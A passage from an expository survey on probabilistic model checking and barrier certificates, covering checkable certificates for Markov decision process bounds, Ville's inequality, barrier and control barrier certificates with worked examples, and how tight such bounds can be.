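|---|---|---|
| largest failure probability ≤ x(s) | worst-action operator raises no entry | none |
| smallest failure probability ≤ x(s) | best-action operator raises no entry | none |
| largest failure probability ≥ x(s) | worst-action operator lowers no entry | some action that supports x(s) can lower the rank |
| smallest failure probability ≥ x(s) | best-action operator lowers no entry | every action can lower the rank |

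### Certificates for expected rewards

Bounds on expected rewards can be checked with the same kind of inequality, with the reward for each step added. For the expected length of the robot's trip, with "wait" removed again, the values 2.1 for the corridor, 2.9 for the edge and 0 for both final states are upper bounds under every policy, because no action gives a result above its state's value. In the corridor, "slow" gives 1 + 0.48 × 2.1 + 0.02 × 2.9 = 2.066 and "fast" gives 1.29, both below 2.1. The edge gives 2.89, which is below 2.9.

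This upper bound does need ranks, because a run that never reaches the target has an infinite total by convention. If the robot could also wait, with a reward of 0, then waiting forever would have an infinite total, but the inequality would still hold, since 0 + 2.1 ≤ 2.1. The certificate therefore has to show that every action can bring the robot closer to a final state. Without the wait action this is easy, because both the corridor and the edge can lead directly to a final state.

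A table of lower bounds on expected rewards needs no ranks if all its entries are finite. The values 2.0 for the corridor and 2.8 for the edge pass the check, so the longest expected trip is between 2.0 and 2.1 steps. An infinite entry can satisfy the inequality even when the true value is finite. For example, if a state earns 1 and then returns to itself or reaches the target with probability ½ each, its true value is 2, but infinity also passes because half of infinity is still infinity. A certificate that claims an infinite value must therefore include a different ranking function, which proves that the system may never reach the target.

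Other researchers have extended certificates to more complicated requirements. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers combinations of requirements on infinite runs and certifies which end components satisfy which requirements. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) covers stochastic games, which are like MDPs with more than one player choosing the actions.

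### Producing certificates, and what they cost

Exact policy iteration produces the tables as a by-product, because the exact solution satisfies the inequalities in both directions. Every table in the upper sequence of interval iteration would also pass the check in exact arithmetic, but many fail in floating-point arithmetic. Near the end of a run, B(x) and x differ only in their last digits, so one rounding error can reverse the inequality.

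Chatterjee and colleagues used two remedies. Safe rounding always rounds the upper table up and the lower table down. Smoothing mixes a little of the old table into each new one, which keeps the values strictly falling or rising and leaves some room for rounding errors. Safe rounding combined with smoothing that kept 5 percent of the old table worked best among the variants of interval iteration.

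They added certificates to Storm and tested them on 447 benchmark instances, limiting each run to 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory. The upper and lower bounds had to agree to within one part in a million in every state. At least one of two methods, exact policy iteration and the best variant of interval iteration, solved and certified 396 instances. Each method solved many instances that the other did not.

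When producing a certificate, policy iteration typically took up to twice as long as an ordinary run, and often much less. Interval iteration usually took 1.5 to 4 times as long, partly because smoothing slows convergence. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, and those with more than 10 million usually timed out.

Storm checked the certificates itself in exact fractions, which exposed bugs in the new code while Chatterjee and colleagues were still writing it. For independent checking, they also wrote a separate program and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant whose small kernel checks every step of a proof. This checker took a few seconds on models with up to about 100,000 states, and usually less than 30 seconds on models with up to about a million. Adding it to exact policy iteration roughly doubled the total running time and caused some further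 instances to exceed the limits. The checker spent much of its time reading the input files.

### What still has to be trusted

A certificate lets the user accept a bound from any source, including a closed-source commercial solver, an experimental algorithm with no correctness proof, or a guess. If the certificate is invalid, the check fails and the user gets no answer instead of a wrong one. Developers can also rewrite the solver for speed without redoing any proofs. The user has to trust only the model, the checker, and the software and hardware that run the checker.

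The model is the weaker part of this guarantee, because the checker works on the full table of states and transitions, and Chatterjee and colleagues did not verify the code that builds this table from a PRISM or JANI description, exports it and reads it back in. Suppose a bug in the builder dropped the robot's "fast" action. The solver would then find a worst case of 0.0040, and the checker would correctly accept a certificate for a bound of 0.005. But the real robot can go fast, in which case it falls with probability 0.0110.

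Comparing the output of two independent builders would catch some errors of this kind. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) describes a binary file format for fully built models that PRISM, Storm and mcsta can all read and write, so one tool can build a model and another can analyse it. Testing the tools against each other revealed many subtle differences in their import and export code. Storm loaded models much faster from this format than from its older text format, so a verified reader for the binary format might also reduce the checker's main bottleneck.

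### Proving the solver correct

The other approach is to verify the solver itself. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* does this for interval iteration. It first proves the algorithm correct for real numbers in Isabelle/HOL, then refines it step by step into low-level code, proving that each step preserves correctness. Safe rounding made this manageable because the proof never has to estimate the size of a rounding error.

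The final theorem guarantees that the true probabilities lie between the two tables returned by the code that actually runs. It does not guarantee that the tables will be close, since rounding could keep them apart. In tests inside mcsta on 49 benchmark instances, each with 1 million to 100 million states, the tables always came within one in a million of each other. The verified code was as fast as the unverified versions, although verified programs are often orders of magnitude slower.

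Unverified code around the verified solver still read the model, merged the end components and converted the probabilities to floating-point numbers. The project considered using certificates instead, with a check that one more round of iteration does not worsen either bound. This check alone shows only that *some* solution of the Bellman equations lies between the bounds, so it would also need proof that the end components had been merged correctly. The ranking functions of Chatterjee and colleagues avoid this problem because their certificates apply to the original model, including its end components. The verified solver has handled larger models, although its tests used a machine with eight times as much memory and timed only the iteration.

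In *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (November 2026), Hartmanns and Modderman verified a different algorithm in Isabelle/HOL, for Markov chains, which have no choices. Path abstraction removes a set of states from the inside of paths and replaces the routes through them with direct transitions that have the same total probability. If the robot always goes fast, removing the edge state means that from the corridor it docks with probability 0.9, falls with probability 0.01 and returns to the corridor with probability 0.09. Removing the return as well gives a probability of falling of 0.01/0.91, the same answer as before.

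The intermediate stages help explain why a system violates its requirement, because they can be used to identify a small group of paths that is already too likely to fail. Hartmanns and Modderman proved that abstraction always produces another Markov chain, that abstracting in stages gives the same result as doing it all at once, and that failure probabilities and expected rewards stay the same. They have not yet turned the verified algorithm into efficient code that a model checker could run.

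## How can one function prove a bound for a system with infinitely many states?

The certificates in the previous section were tables with one number per state. When there are infinitely many states, a formula can replace the table, and algebra can sometimes confirm the required inequality for all states at once. A formula that passes this check is a barrier certificate.

### The barrier theorem

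Start with a system that has no choices of action. Let B be a function that assigns a number to each state, and suppose that:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state x
- E[B(next state) | x] ≤ B(x) for every safe state x

Here E[B(next state) | x] is the average value of B after one step from x. If all these conditions hold, a run that starts at x enters the unsafe set with probability at most B(x), however long the run lasts.

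The same function B bounds the probability of failure from every starting state. If B is at most 0.01 throughout a starting region, then the probability of failure is at most 0.01 from any state in that region. Prajna showed that if the starting state is random, the average of B over the possible starts is also a bound.

Kushner gives an example with infinitely many states and noise that never stops. A controller measures an error x at random moments and keeps acting on the latest measurement until the next one arrives. After a short wait the error has shrunk, but after a long wait the controller has overcorrected and the error has changed sign. Each measured error is therefore the previous one times a random factor A. Suppose A is 0.5 or −1.3 with equal probability, independently each time, and the system fails if |x| ever reaches 1.

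One candidate is B(x) = x², which is never negative and is at least 1 on the unsafe set. The average of A² is (0.25 + 1.69)/2 = 0.97, so the average next value of B is 0.97x², which is never above x². So if the error starts at 0.1, it reaches 1 with probability at most 0.01, even over an unbounded horizon.

B(x) = |x| also satisfies the condition, since the average of |A| is 0.9, but it gives a weaker bound of 0.1. B(x) = |x|³ doesn't satisfy it, because the average of |A|³ is about 1.16. Kushner noted that a larger power gives a better bound if it satisfies the condition, but that sufficiently large powers usually don't.

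### Ville's inequality

The theorem follows from an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. Ville's inequality extends Markov's inequality, which is simpler and concerns a single random quantity. If the quantity is never negative and its average is m, then for any positive number a, the probability that the quantity is at least a is at most m/a. Otherwise, the values that are at least a would contribute more than m to the average, and there would be no negative values to offset them.

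A gambler starts with £1, can't borrow, and plays only games that are fair or unfavourable. The gambler may choose the stakes in any way, including based on earlier results. After any fixed number of rounds, the average fortune is at most £1, so by Markov's inequality the probability that the gambler has £100 or more after round 50 is at most 1/100.

This doesn't rule out that the gambler had £100 after round 30 and then lost it. One could add up the bounds for all 50 rounds, but the total is 1/2, and after 100 rounds it reaches 1, which is useless as a bound. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler *ever* has £100 or more is at most 1/100, no matter how long the game goes on. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) describes this as Markov's inequality with a search over time steps added, without loosening the bound.

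In general, let M₀, M₁, M₂, … be a non-negative supermartingale with a known starting value M₀, such as the gambler's fortune. For any a > 0, the probability that the sequence ever reaches a or more is at most M₀/a.

*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) and *SCARCE* (2026) both give a short proof, which for the gambler runs as follows:

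1. Let the gambler stop playing as soon as the fortune reaches £100. This does not affect whether it ever reaches £100, only what happens afterwards.
2. In each round the gambler has either stopped, so that the fortune stays the same, or plays a game that does not raise it on average. After N rounds the average fortune is therefore still at most £1.
3. A gambler who reached £100 at any time in those N rounds still has it at the end. Markov's inequality, applied only to the fortune after round N, shows that this happens with probability at most 1/100.
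4. The bound is the same for every N, so it also holds when N grows without limit.

The inequality fails if the gambler can borrow without limit. Suppose the gambler starts with £1, bets £1 on a fair coin and doubles the stake after every loss. A win is certain to come eventually, and the first one recovers all the losses and adds £1. The fortune therefore reaches £2 with probability 1, although the inequality would give at most 1/2. Barrier certificates are required to be nonnegative to rule out such cases.

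We prove the barrier theorem by following the value of B along a run of the system and freezing the run when it first enters the unsafe set. Freezing is necessary because the theorem restricts the average change of B only at safe states, so B could rise on average after a failure. The values of B along the frozen run form a non-negative supermartingale that starts at B(x). If the run fails, this sequence reaches 1 or more. By Ville's inequality, the probability of that is at most B(x), so the probability of failure is also at most B(x).

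Kushner's bounds from the 1960s and the method in *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* are both based on this inequality. A longer 2007 article by Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, also covers systems without probabilities. For these systems, a barrier certificate proves that no run from the starting region ever enters the unsafe set.

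### The same inequality as for a finite table

On a finite Markov chain, B is a list of numbers, and the conditions are the ones from the previous section. The Bellman operator assigns 1 to each unsafe state and the average next value to each safe one, so it raises no entry of B exactly when B is at least 1 on the unsafe set and does not rise on average elsewhere. The table for the delivery robot (corridor 0.012, edge 0.111, fallen 1, docked 0) is therefore a barrier certificate for both "always fast" and "always slow".

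The previous section's proof, which applies the monotone Bellman operator step by step, also works for a continuous state, with the average next value computed as an integral instead of a sum. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) uses an argument of this kind for finite horizons.

The exact computation needs a new function for every step, each defined by an integral at every state. Chen and colleagues note that this is generally intractable for systems with many dimensions. A barrier certificate B replaces this computation with one inequality. The difficulty is finding B and then proving the inequality for infinitely many states.

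Two certificates can also be combined by taking the smaller of their values at each state. Bujorianu, Wisniewski and Boulougouris (2021) note in *Stochastic Safety for Markov Chains* that if both functions are valid barriers, the resulting function is too. The average of the smaller value is never above the average of either one, so the new function doesn't rise on average. For example, if one certificate gives good bounds near the robot's dock and another gives good bounds far from it, the combination gives the better of the two bounds in each place.

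### Allowing B to rise

Many systems have no useful function that meets the third condition exactly. B cannot fall from the state where it is lowest, so its average stays level only if every possible next state has that same lowest value.

Normally distributed noise can carry the state anywhere in a single step. A continuous B would then have to be constant, and since it must be at least 1 on the unsafe set, it would be at least 1 everywhere. It therefore can't give a failure bound below 1. This is correct for an unbounded horizon, because if every step has a chance of failure, however small, that never shrinks towards zero, the system eventually fails with probability 1.

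If the noise is bounded, the system may stay safe for ever. A function could prove this if it had a flat bottom wide enough to contain everywhere the noise can take the state. But a function such as x² has a single lowest point, and any noise there moves the state off it and raises the function's value. Kushner's controller avoided the problem because its noise is multiplied by the error, so it disappears when the error is zero. Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, make the same point about smooth systems in general, and criticise the earlier method of Prajna and colleagues for requiring a true supermartingale.

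The remedy is to let B rise by a small amount c ≥ 0 on average in each step:

E[B(next state) | x] ≤ B(x) + c for every safe state x.

If B is also non-negative and at least 1 on the unsafe set, the probability of failing within T steps is at most B(x) + cT.

The proof again freezes the run at its first unsafe state. The average value of B starts at B(x) and rises by at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most B(x) + cT. If the run has failed by then, B is at least 1 at the frozen state. By Markov's inequality, the probability of failure within T steps is therefore at most B(x) + cT.

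If c is 0, the bound does not depend on the horizon and reduces to the original theorem. If c is positive, the bound grows with the horizon and eventually exceeds 1, where it gives no information. If the allowance varies from step to step, the sum of the allowances replaces cT.

Bounds of this type go back to Kushner's *Finite time stochastic stability and the analysis of tracking systems* (1966). Steinhardt and Tedrake call a function with this property a c-martingale. They draw an analogy with amortised analysis, which bounds the total resources used by a long series of computer operations. If B grows only slowly on average and must be large before the system fails, failure is unlikely soon.

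They applied the idea to a pendulum that a controller holds upright. The system takes 100 steps per second and fails if the pendulum tilts 30 degrees. Their B grows exponentially with the square of the distance from the upright position. They compare B with its value at failure, which is at least about 30 million, instead of scaling that value to 1. The small rises in B over the 360,000 steps in an hour add up to a small fraction of that value. The resulting bound on the probability of failure within the hour was below one in a thousand for a fairly large region of starting positions and speeds.

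### A worked example

Suppose a cart tries to stay in the middle of a track. Its position is x, with 0 in the middle, and each step halves the distance from the middle and adds noise:

next x = 0.5x + w,

where w is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, independently at each step. The cart fails when |x| reaches 1. It starts at 0, and the question is how likely it is to fail within 10 steps.

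Take B(x) = x², which is never negative and is at least 1 whenever |x| ≥ 1. Its average next value is

E[(0.5x + w)²] = 0.25x² + x · E[w] + E[w²].

The middle term is 0 because w has mean 0. The last term is the variance of w, which is 0.05² = 0.0025. The average change in B is therefore

0.25x² + 0.0025 − x² = 0.0025 − 0.75x².

This is never more than 0.0025, so c = 0.0025 works. Some values show where the rise comes from:

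| Position x | B(x) | Average next value of B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | +0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.065 | −0.185 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.205 | −0.605 |

On average, B rises only within about 0.058 of the middle and falls quickly further out. The table illustrates this, but the proof is the formula above it, which covers every position.

From x = 0, the cart fails within 10 steps with probability at most 0 + 10 × 0.0025 = 0.025. From x = 0.3, the bound is 0.09 + 0.025 = 0.115. The true probabilities are far smaller, because the noise would have to push the cart very far against the pull toward the middle.

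From 0, the bound reaches 1 after 400 steps. A slightly different calculation delays this. Suppose that

E[B(next state) | x] ≤ (1 − c) · B(x) + c for every safe state x.

Then the expected value of the remaining margin, 1 − B(x), after each step is at least 1 − c times its current value. The probability of staying safe for T steps is therefore at least (1 − c)ᵀ · (1 − B(x)). This is a special case of a result that Chen and colleagues review and prove again using the Bellman operator.

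The cart satisfies this stronger condition with the same c, because 0.25x² + 0.0025 is at most 0.9975x² + 0.0025. The bound for 10 steps hardly changes, at 0.0247. For 400 steps it is about 0.63 instead of 1, and it stays below 1 for every finite horizon. Steinhardt and Tedrake note that Kushner had already derived bounds with this exponential form. They consider it the correct form for long horizons, although their own theorems use the simpler sum.

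### Every action, or one chosen action

If the system has actions, the average next value of B depends on the action as well as the state. Bounding the failure probability under every policy requires the inequality to hold for every available action in every safe state. The proof then covers even policies that depend on the whole history or choose at random, because B rises on average by at most c whichever action the policy picks.

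To certify a controller, it is enough that each safe state has at least one action for which the inequality holds. In *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates*, Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani (2019) call a function B that meets this condition a control barrier certificate. B also provides the controller, which takes an action that satisfies the inequality in the current state. If there are finitely many actions, the controller can take the one that gives the smallest average next value of B.

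For example, the cart could have two actions. "Brake" moves it from x to 0.5x + w, as before, and "coast" moves it to 1.5x + w. Under "coast", the average change in x² is 1.25x² + 0.0025, which is over 1.25 near the ends of the track. With this B, a bound over all policies would need a c of about 1.25, so it would give no information even for one step. No other function could give a good bound for all policies either, because a cart that starts at 0 and always coasts fails within 10 steps with probability at least 0.69. But a controller that always brakes still has the bound of 0.025.

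The designer can also allow the controller some freedom. Suppose a bound of 0.03 over 10 steps is good enough, so that c can be 0.003. "Coast" then satisfies the inequality wherever 1.25x² ≤ 0.0005, or within 0.02 of the middle. The software can choose either action there, provided it brakes everywhere else, and an update that changes how it chooses doesn't require a new proof.

Finding B while also choosing the controller's actions is harder than checking a given controller, and a certificate may not exist. Jagtap and colleagues point out that no algorithm is guaranteed to find a certificate whenever one exists.

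Jagtap and colleagues also extend the method to requirements that depend on the order of events. In their running example, a system that starts in a region X₀ must not visit both X₁ and X₂ within a short horizon. It can break this rule by visiting X₁ and then X₂, or X₂ and then X₁. They use an automaton to track the run, as in model checking, and split each way of breaking the rule into stages.

Suppose one certificate shows that the system reaches either X₁ or X₂ from X₀ with probability at most 0.1. Others show that it then gets from X₁ to X₂ with probability at most 0.2, and from X₂ to X₁ with probability at most 0.3. Each of these bounds must hold from every point of the region where its stage starts, because the previous stage may end anywhere in that region. The probability of breaking the rule is at most 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.05, so the system obeys it with probability at least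 0.95.

The first stage has a single certificate for both regions because separate certificates could require different actions in the same state, and the system can follow only one controller at a time. For later stages, the controller switches when the automaton changes mode. If the search finds no certificate for a stage, Jagtap and colleagues use 1 as that stage's bound. The product of the bounds can still be small if the other stages have small bounds.

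### Continuous time

Physical systems move continuously, and engineers often describe them with a stochastic differential equation, dx = f(x) dt + g(x) dw. Here f gives the average direction and speed of movement, g gives the strength of the noise, and w is a Wiener process, a standard model of continuous random motion. There is no next step, so the theorem uses the average rate of change of B instead. For a single variable x, this rate is

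f(x) · B′(x) + ½ · g(x)² · B″(x).

The first term is the effect of the average movement, and the second is the effect of the noise. Noise raises B on average wherever the graph of B curves upwards, just as the variance of w raised x² in the cart example.

If B is smooth, non-negative and at least 1 on the unsafe set, and this rate is never positive, then the probability that a system starting at x ever fails is again at most B(x). If the rate is at most c, the probability of failing within time T is at most B(x) + cT. For dx = −x dt + 0.1 dw and B(x) = x², the rate is −2x² + 0.01, which is at most 0.01, so a system that starts at 0 reaches |x| = 1 within 5 units of time with probability at most 0.05.

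Prajna's version of the theorem requires the conditions to hold only on a bounded region of states, and it treats a run as stopped once it leaves that region. The bound therefore covers only failures that happen before the run leaves. The modeller has to either choose the region so that a run that leaves it safely can't return and then fail, or count leaving as a failure.

Prajna also applied the method to hybrid systems, which change continuously but also switch suddenly between modes, as a heater does when it turns on and off. For these systems, the certificate has a separate function for each mode, and the rate of change includes the average effect of random switches.

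## How tight are barrier bounds, and does a tight certificate always exist?

A valid barrier bound can be far above the true failure probability. The cart in the previous section, which moves from x to 0.5x + w at each step, is an extreme case. With B(x) = x², the bound on the probability of failing within 10 steps from the middle was 0.025, but the true probability is below 10⁻⁶⁰. The standard deviation of the cart's position never exceeds 0.058, and the cart fails only at a distance of 1 from the middle, more than 17 standard deviations away.

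### Where the looseness comes from

The gap exists partly because the bound adds the full allowance, c = 0.0025, at every step, wherever the cart is. The true average of x² levels off at about 0.0033 while the bound keeps rising, so this part of the gap grows with the horizon.

The rest of the gap, more than 60 orders of magnitude, comes from Markov's inequality, which uses only the average of x². That average would also be 0.0033 if x² were 1 with probability 0.0033 and 0 otherwise. The bound has to hold in that case too, because Markov's inequality doesn't account for how rare large deviations are under a normal distribution.

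A steeper function gives more weight to large deviations, so its average carries more information about them. For B(x) = x⁴, the average next value is

E[(0.5x + w)⁴] = 0.0625x⁴ + 0.00375x² + 0.00001875.

The average change is therefore −0.9375x⁴ + 0.00375x² + 0.00001875. It is largest at x² = 0.002, where it equals 0.0000225. The bound for 10 steps is 0.000225, about a hundredth of the bound from x². The same calculation for x⁶ gives a bound of about 0.000005.

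The exponential B(x) = e^(100(x² − 1)) gives a far smaller bound. It has the same general shape as the function Steinhardt and Tedrake used for their pendulum. Its average next value is √2 · e^(50x² − 100), and its average rise is largest at x = 0, where it is about 0.41 · e⁻¹⁰⁰. Since B(0) = e⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound for 10 steps is about 5.1 · e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁴³. The system and the theorem are unchanged, so the whole improvement comes from the choice of function.

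### The exact recursion behind the bound

Chen and colleagues explain barrier bounds by comparing them with the exact answer. Let Vₖ(x) be the probability of failing within k steps from x, which value iteration computes as follows:

- V₀(x) = 1 if x is unsafe, and 0 otherwise
- Vₖ₊₁(x) = 1 if x is unsafe, and E[Vₖ(next state) | x] otherwise

A barrier certificate gives an easily calculated upper bound Uₖ(x) on Vₖ(x). With a constant allowance c, the bound is Uₖ(x) = B(x) + ck.

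A more general condition also has a growth factor r > 0:

E[B(next state) | x] ≤ r · B(x) + β for every safe state x.

The corresponding formula is Uₖ(x) = rᵏ · B(x) + β(1 + r + … + rᵏ⁻¹). On safe states, the condition guarantees that Uₖ stays above Vₖ from one step to the next. On unsafe states, Vₖ is always 1, so Uₖ must not drop below 1 there, but it might if r is less than 1.

Earlier methods prevented this by requiring r + β ≥ 1, which ensures that a value of at least 1 can never fall below 1. Chen and colleagues point out that this is stricter than necessary, because B may be well above 1 on the unsafe states and can then shrink somewhat without falling below 1. At any given state, Uₖ either rises with every step or falls with every step, so checking the first and last values is enough. Their relaxed certificate therefore requires only B ≥ 1 and U_T ≥ 1 on the unsafe set, where T is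 the horizon, and allows β to be negative.

They tested this on a system that multiplies its state by a random factor between −1.5 and 0.5 at each step. It starts at −0.9 and fails if it leaves the interval from −1 to 1 within 50 steps. The true failure probability is 0.232. Polynomials of degree 6 gave these bounds:

| Growth factor r | Earlier condition | Relaxed condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5903 | 0.5896 |
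| 0.998 | 0.6225 | 0.5891 |
| 0.990 | 0.7428 | 0.5915 |

The relaxed condition makes the result much less sensitive to r, which the user has to choose in advance. But the best bound hardly improves, from 0.5903 to 0.5891, and is still two and a half times the true value. The relaxed condition gave no improvement on a second system, a random walk over 20 steps. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens when the existing bounds are already quite tight, but the best bound there was 0.19 and the true probability is below 0.06.

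### A different function for each step

Over a finite horizon, a single function B with a constant allowance c for its rise at each step sometimes can't give a good bound, whatever its shape. Suppose a machine counts steps and always fails at step 11, so it never fails within 10. B must climb from its starting value to at least 1 in 11 steps, rising by at most c each time. The bound on the probability of failure within 10 steps, B(start) + 10c, is therefore at least 10/11, although the true probability is 0.

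The remedy is to use a separate function Bₖ for each number k of remaining steps. Each function must be non-negative and at least 1 on the unsafe set, and the condition links each one to the next:

E[Bₖ₋₁(next state) | x] ≤ Bₖ(x) + βₖ for every safe state x.

The probability of failing within T steps is then at most B_T(x) plus the sum of the allowances βₖ. This removes the obstacle in the counting example, because Bₖ can equal the exact probability Vₖ with every allowance set to 0.

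*Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) applies this idea to systems with moving obstacles. Because each step has its own function, the unsafe set can change from step to step. The alternative is to add the obstacles' positions to the state, which makes the unsafe set fixed but increases the number of dimensions.

In one test without obstacles, each step multiplied the state by 1.05 and added noise. The bound on the probability of failing within 10 steps was 0.13 with a single polynomial of degree 30 and 0.03 with a series of polynomials of degree 4. The series took a fraction of a second to find, while the single polynomial took more than two minutes. For a four-dimensional model of a quadrotor with one moving obstacle, the bound fell from an uninformative 1 to 0.05.

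The obstacle results need some caution because the theorem of Mazouz and colleagues uses one index for both elapsed time and remaining steps. With k of T steps remaining, the obstacle should be at its position for time T − k, but the theorem as written runs its motion backwards. In several other rows of their results, the components don't add up to the stated bound.

Varying the function doesn't always help. For the cart, the best series of quadratics gives a bound of 0.0247, the same as the exponential formula in the previous section, because every quadratic in the series must still reach 1 at the ends of the track.

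For continuous-time systems, Ghanbarpour, Berger and Sankaranarayanan's *Controlled Supermartingale Functions for Stochastic Differential Equations* requires the average rate of change of a certificate B to be at most λ(t) · B, where the scaling factor λ(t) is a function of time that is never positive. For dx = −0.5x dt − 0.2x dw and B(x) = x², the rate is −0.96x², so λ = −0.96 works and the average of B shrinks exponentially. If the system starts at 0.5, the probability that |x| is at least 1 at time 5 is at most 0.25 · e^(−4.8), or about 0.002.

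That bound applies to a single moment. The bound on failing at *any* time up to 5 is still B(0.5) = 0.25, because the system is most likely to fail early, before B has shrunk. Ghanbarpour and colleagues used the method to find controllers with whole-horizon failure bounds of 0.05 for two systems over 10 units of time, and 0.25 for a pendulum over 5.

The shrinking average is more useful for an unbounded horizon. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Unbounded-Time Safety Verification of Stochastic Differential Dynamics*, call a function with this property an exponential barrier certificate. By Ville's inequality, the probability of a first failure after time T is at most the average of B at time T. In the example, this is at most 0.25 · e^(−9.6) for T = 10, or about 0.00002. The total failure probability is therefore at most 0.00002 plus the probability of failing in the first 10 units of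 time. Any finite-horizon method can bound that probability, and Feng and colleagues use a time-dependent barrier.

### Looking several steps ahead

Another way to relax the condition is to let B rise for a few steps, provided that it comes back down. Anand, Murali and colleagues, in *k-Inductive Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, require that B rises on average by at most c in one step and not at all over k steps. The bound for an unbounded horizon is then

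k · B(x) + c · k(k − 1)/2.

The proof splits the run into k interleaved sequences. With k = 3, for example, the first contains steps 0, 3, 6, ... and the second contains steps 1, 4, 7, .... B is a supermartingale along each sequence, so Ville's inequality applies to each one. The expected values of B at the start of the sequences are at most B(x), B(x) + c, B(x) + 2c and so on, and adding these gives the bound.

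Anand and colleagues give an example of a Markov chain with seven numbered states and a true failure probability of 0.01. The chain starts at state 0.2 and moves to 0.3 or 0.5 with equal probability, and state 10 is unsafe. No linear function satisfies the ordinary condition, because it would have to decrease with x to avoid rising on the first step and increase with x to be large at 10. But B(x) = 0.1x + 0.01 is valid with k = 3 and c = 0.02. Anand and colleagues derive a failure bound of 0.21 using 0.05 as the limit on B at the start, but B is 0.03 there, which gives a bound of 0.15. An ordinary certificate that can take any value at each state would give a bound of exactly 0.01.

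Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, use a short series of functions, B₀ to B_ℓ, and only the last has to be a supermartingale. Each earlier function limits the average next value of the function after it. They test this on a system that moves exactly like the cart but starts between 2 and 2.3, with only the interval from 1.6 to 1.9 unsafe. The first step normally takes it past the unsafe interval to somewhere near 1. To land in the interval, it would need noise of at least nine standard deviations, so the true failure probability is below 10⁻¹⁸. The bounds were:

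| Certificate | Bound on failure probability |
|---|---|
| one polynomial of degree 3 | 0.994 |
| one polynomial of degree 6 | 0.892 |
| one polynomial of degree 10 | 0.611 |
| three polynomials of degree 3 | 0.73 |
| four polynomials of degree 3, with k = 3 for the last | 0.505 |

The series of cubics improves on a single cubic, but even the best bound is far from the true probability. A good barrier here must drop from at least 1 at x = 1.9 to almost 0 at x = 2, and low-degree polynomials can't change that abruptly while staying non-negative elsewhere.

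The method did better on a two-dimensional predator–prey model. Oumer and colleagues found no ordinary certificate of degree 8 or less, but they proved a failure bound of 0.144 using two polynomials of degree 5.

### Does a tight certificate exist?

For an unbounded horizon, a perfectly tight certificate always exists. Let p(x) be the exact probability of ever failing from x. It is never negative, and it equals 1 on the unsafe set. At a safe state, the probability of failing is the average of the probabilities after one step, so E[p(next state) | x] = p(x). So p satisfies all three conditions of the barrier theorem, and the bound it gives is the true probability. The failure probability from x is therefore at most 0.01, for example, if and only if some barrier certificate has B(x) ≤ 0.01.

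For a finite horizon, the functions Vₖ are an exact certificate in the same way, with a different function for each step.

A search may therefore fail or return a poor bound because the program considered too few functions, even though a good certificate exists. The exact function p is usually impossible to write down, so programs search within a family such as the polynomials up to some degree. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) note in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* that polynomials of sufficiently high degree come as close to p as desired when the state space is closed and bounded. However, the user doesn't know in advance which degree is enough, and searching at a higher degree takes more computation.

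### Reaching a goal safely

A delivery robot must reach its dock as well as avoid the drop, which is a reach-avoid requirement. The useful guarantee is a lower bound on the probability of success, which an ordinary barrier certificate can't provide. If the cart never moved, x² would never increase, so it would correctly certify that the cart is safe even though the cart would never reach its destination.

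For an unbounded horizon, Anand and colleagues require B to fall on average by at least some fixed δ > 0 at every safe state outside the goal. B can't fall below 0, so with probability 1 the run eventually reaches either the goal or the unsafe set. It reaches the unsafe set first with probability at most B(x), so it reaches the goal safely with probability at least 1 − B(x).

Suppose the cart starts at 0.3 and has to get within 0.1 of the middle. The average change in x² is 0.0025 − 0.75x², which is at most −0.005 whenever the cart is outside the goal. The condition holds with δ = 0.005, so the cart reaches the goal before it fails with probability at least 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

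Over a finite horizon, the run might reach neither the goal nor the unsafe set. The exact probability of success again follows a backward recursion, equal to 1 at the goal and 0 on the unsafe set. Chen and colleagues bound it from below by reversing their inequalities. B must be at most 1 at the goal and at most 0 everywhere else, and its average next value must be at least r · B(x) + β at safe states outside the goal. The final formula U_T must also be at most 1 at the goal and at most 0 on the unsafe set. Then U_T(x) is a lower bound on the probability of success from x.

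For the system with a random factor and the goal of getting within 0.6 of zero, the true probability of success is 0.771. The proven lower bound was 0.203 with polynomials of degree 2 and 0.608 with degree 14. An earlier method gave 0.159 and 0.573.

A lower bound on the failure probability shows how much an upper bound could still improve. Some earlier conditions for lower bounds required the barrier function to be bounded. Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, point out that this rules out every polynomial except a constant when the state space is unbounded, and a constant proves only that the failure probability is at least 0. Their new conditions drop the requirement, partly by reversing the inequalities of Chen and colleagues. They also remove a similar restriction from the earlier conditions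 for reach-avoid requirements in continuous time.

### Requirements on infinite runs

Abate and colleagues also give certificates for requirements on infinite runs, such as the earlier one that a robot keep returning to its charger. These certificates cover every requirement that linear temporal logic can express, and they use an automaton to track the run, as in model checking.

The certificate has two parts. The first is a region I of states and a barrier V₀ that bounds the probability of ever leaving I. The second proves that a run that stays in I meets the requirement with probability 1. Together they show that a run starting from state x meets the requirement with probability at least 1 − V₀(x).

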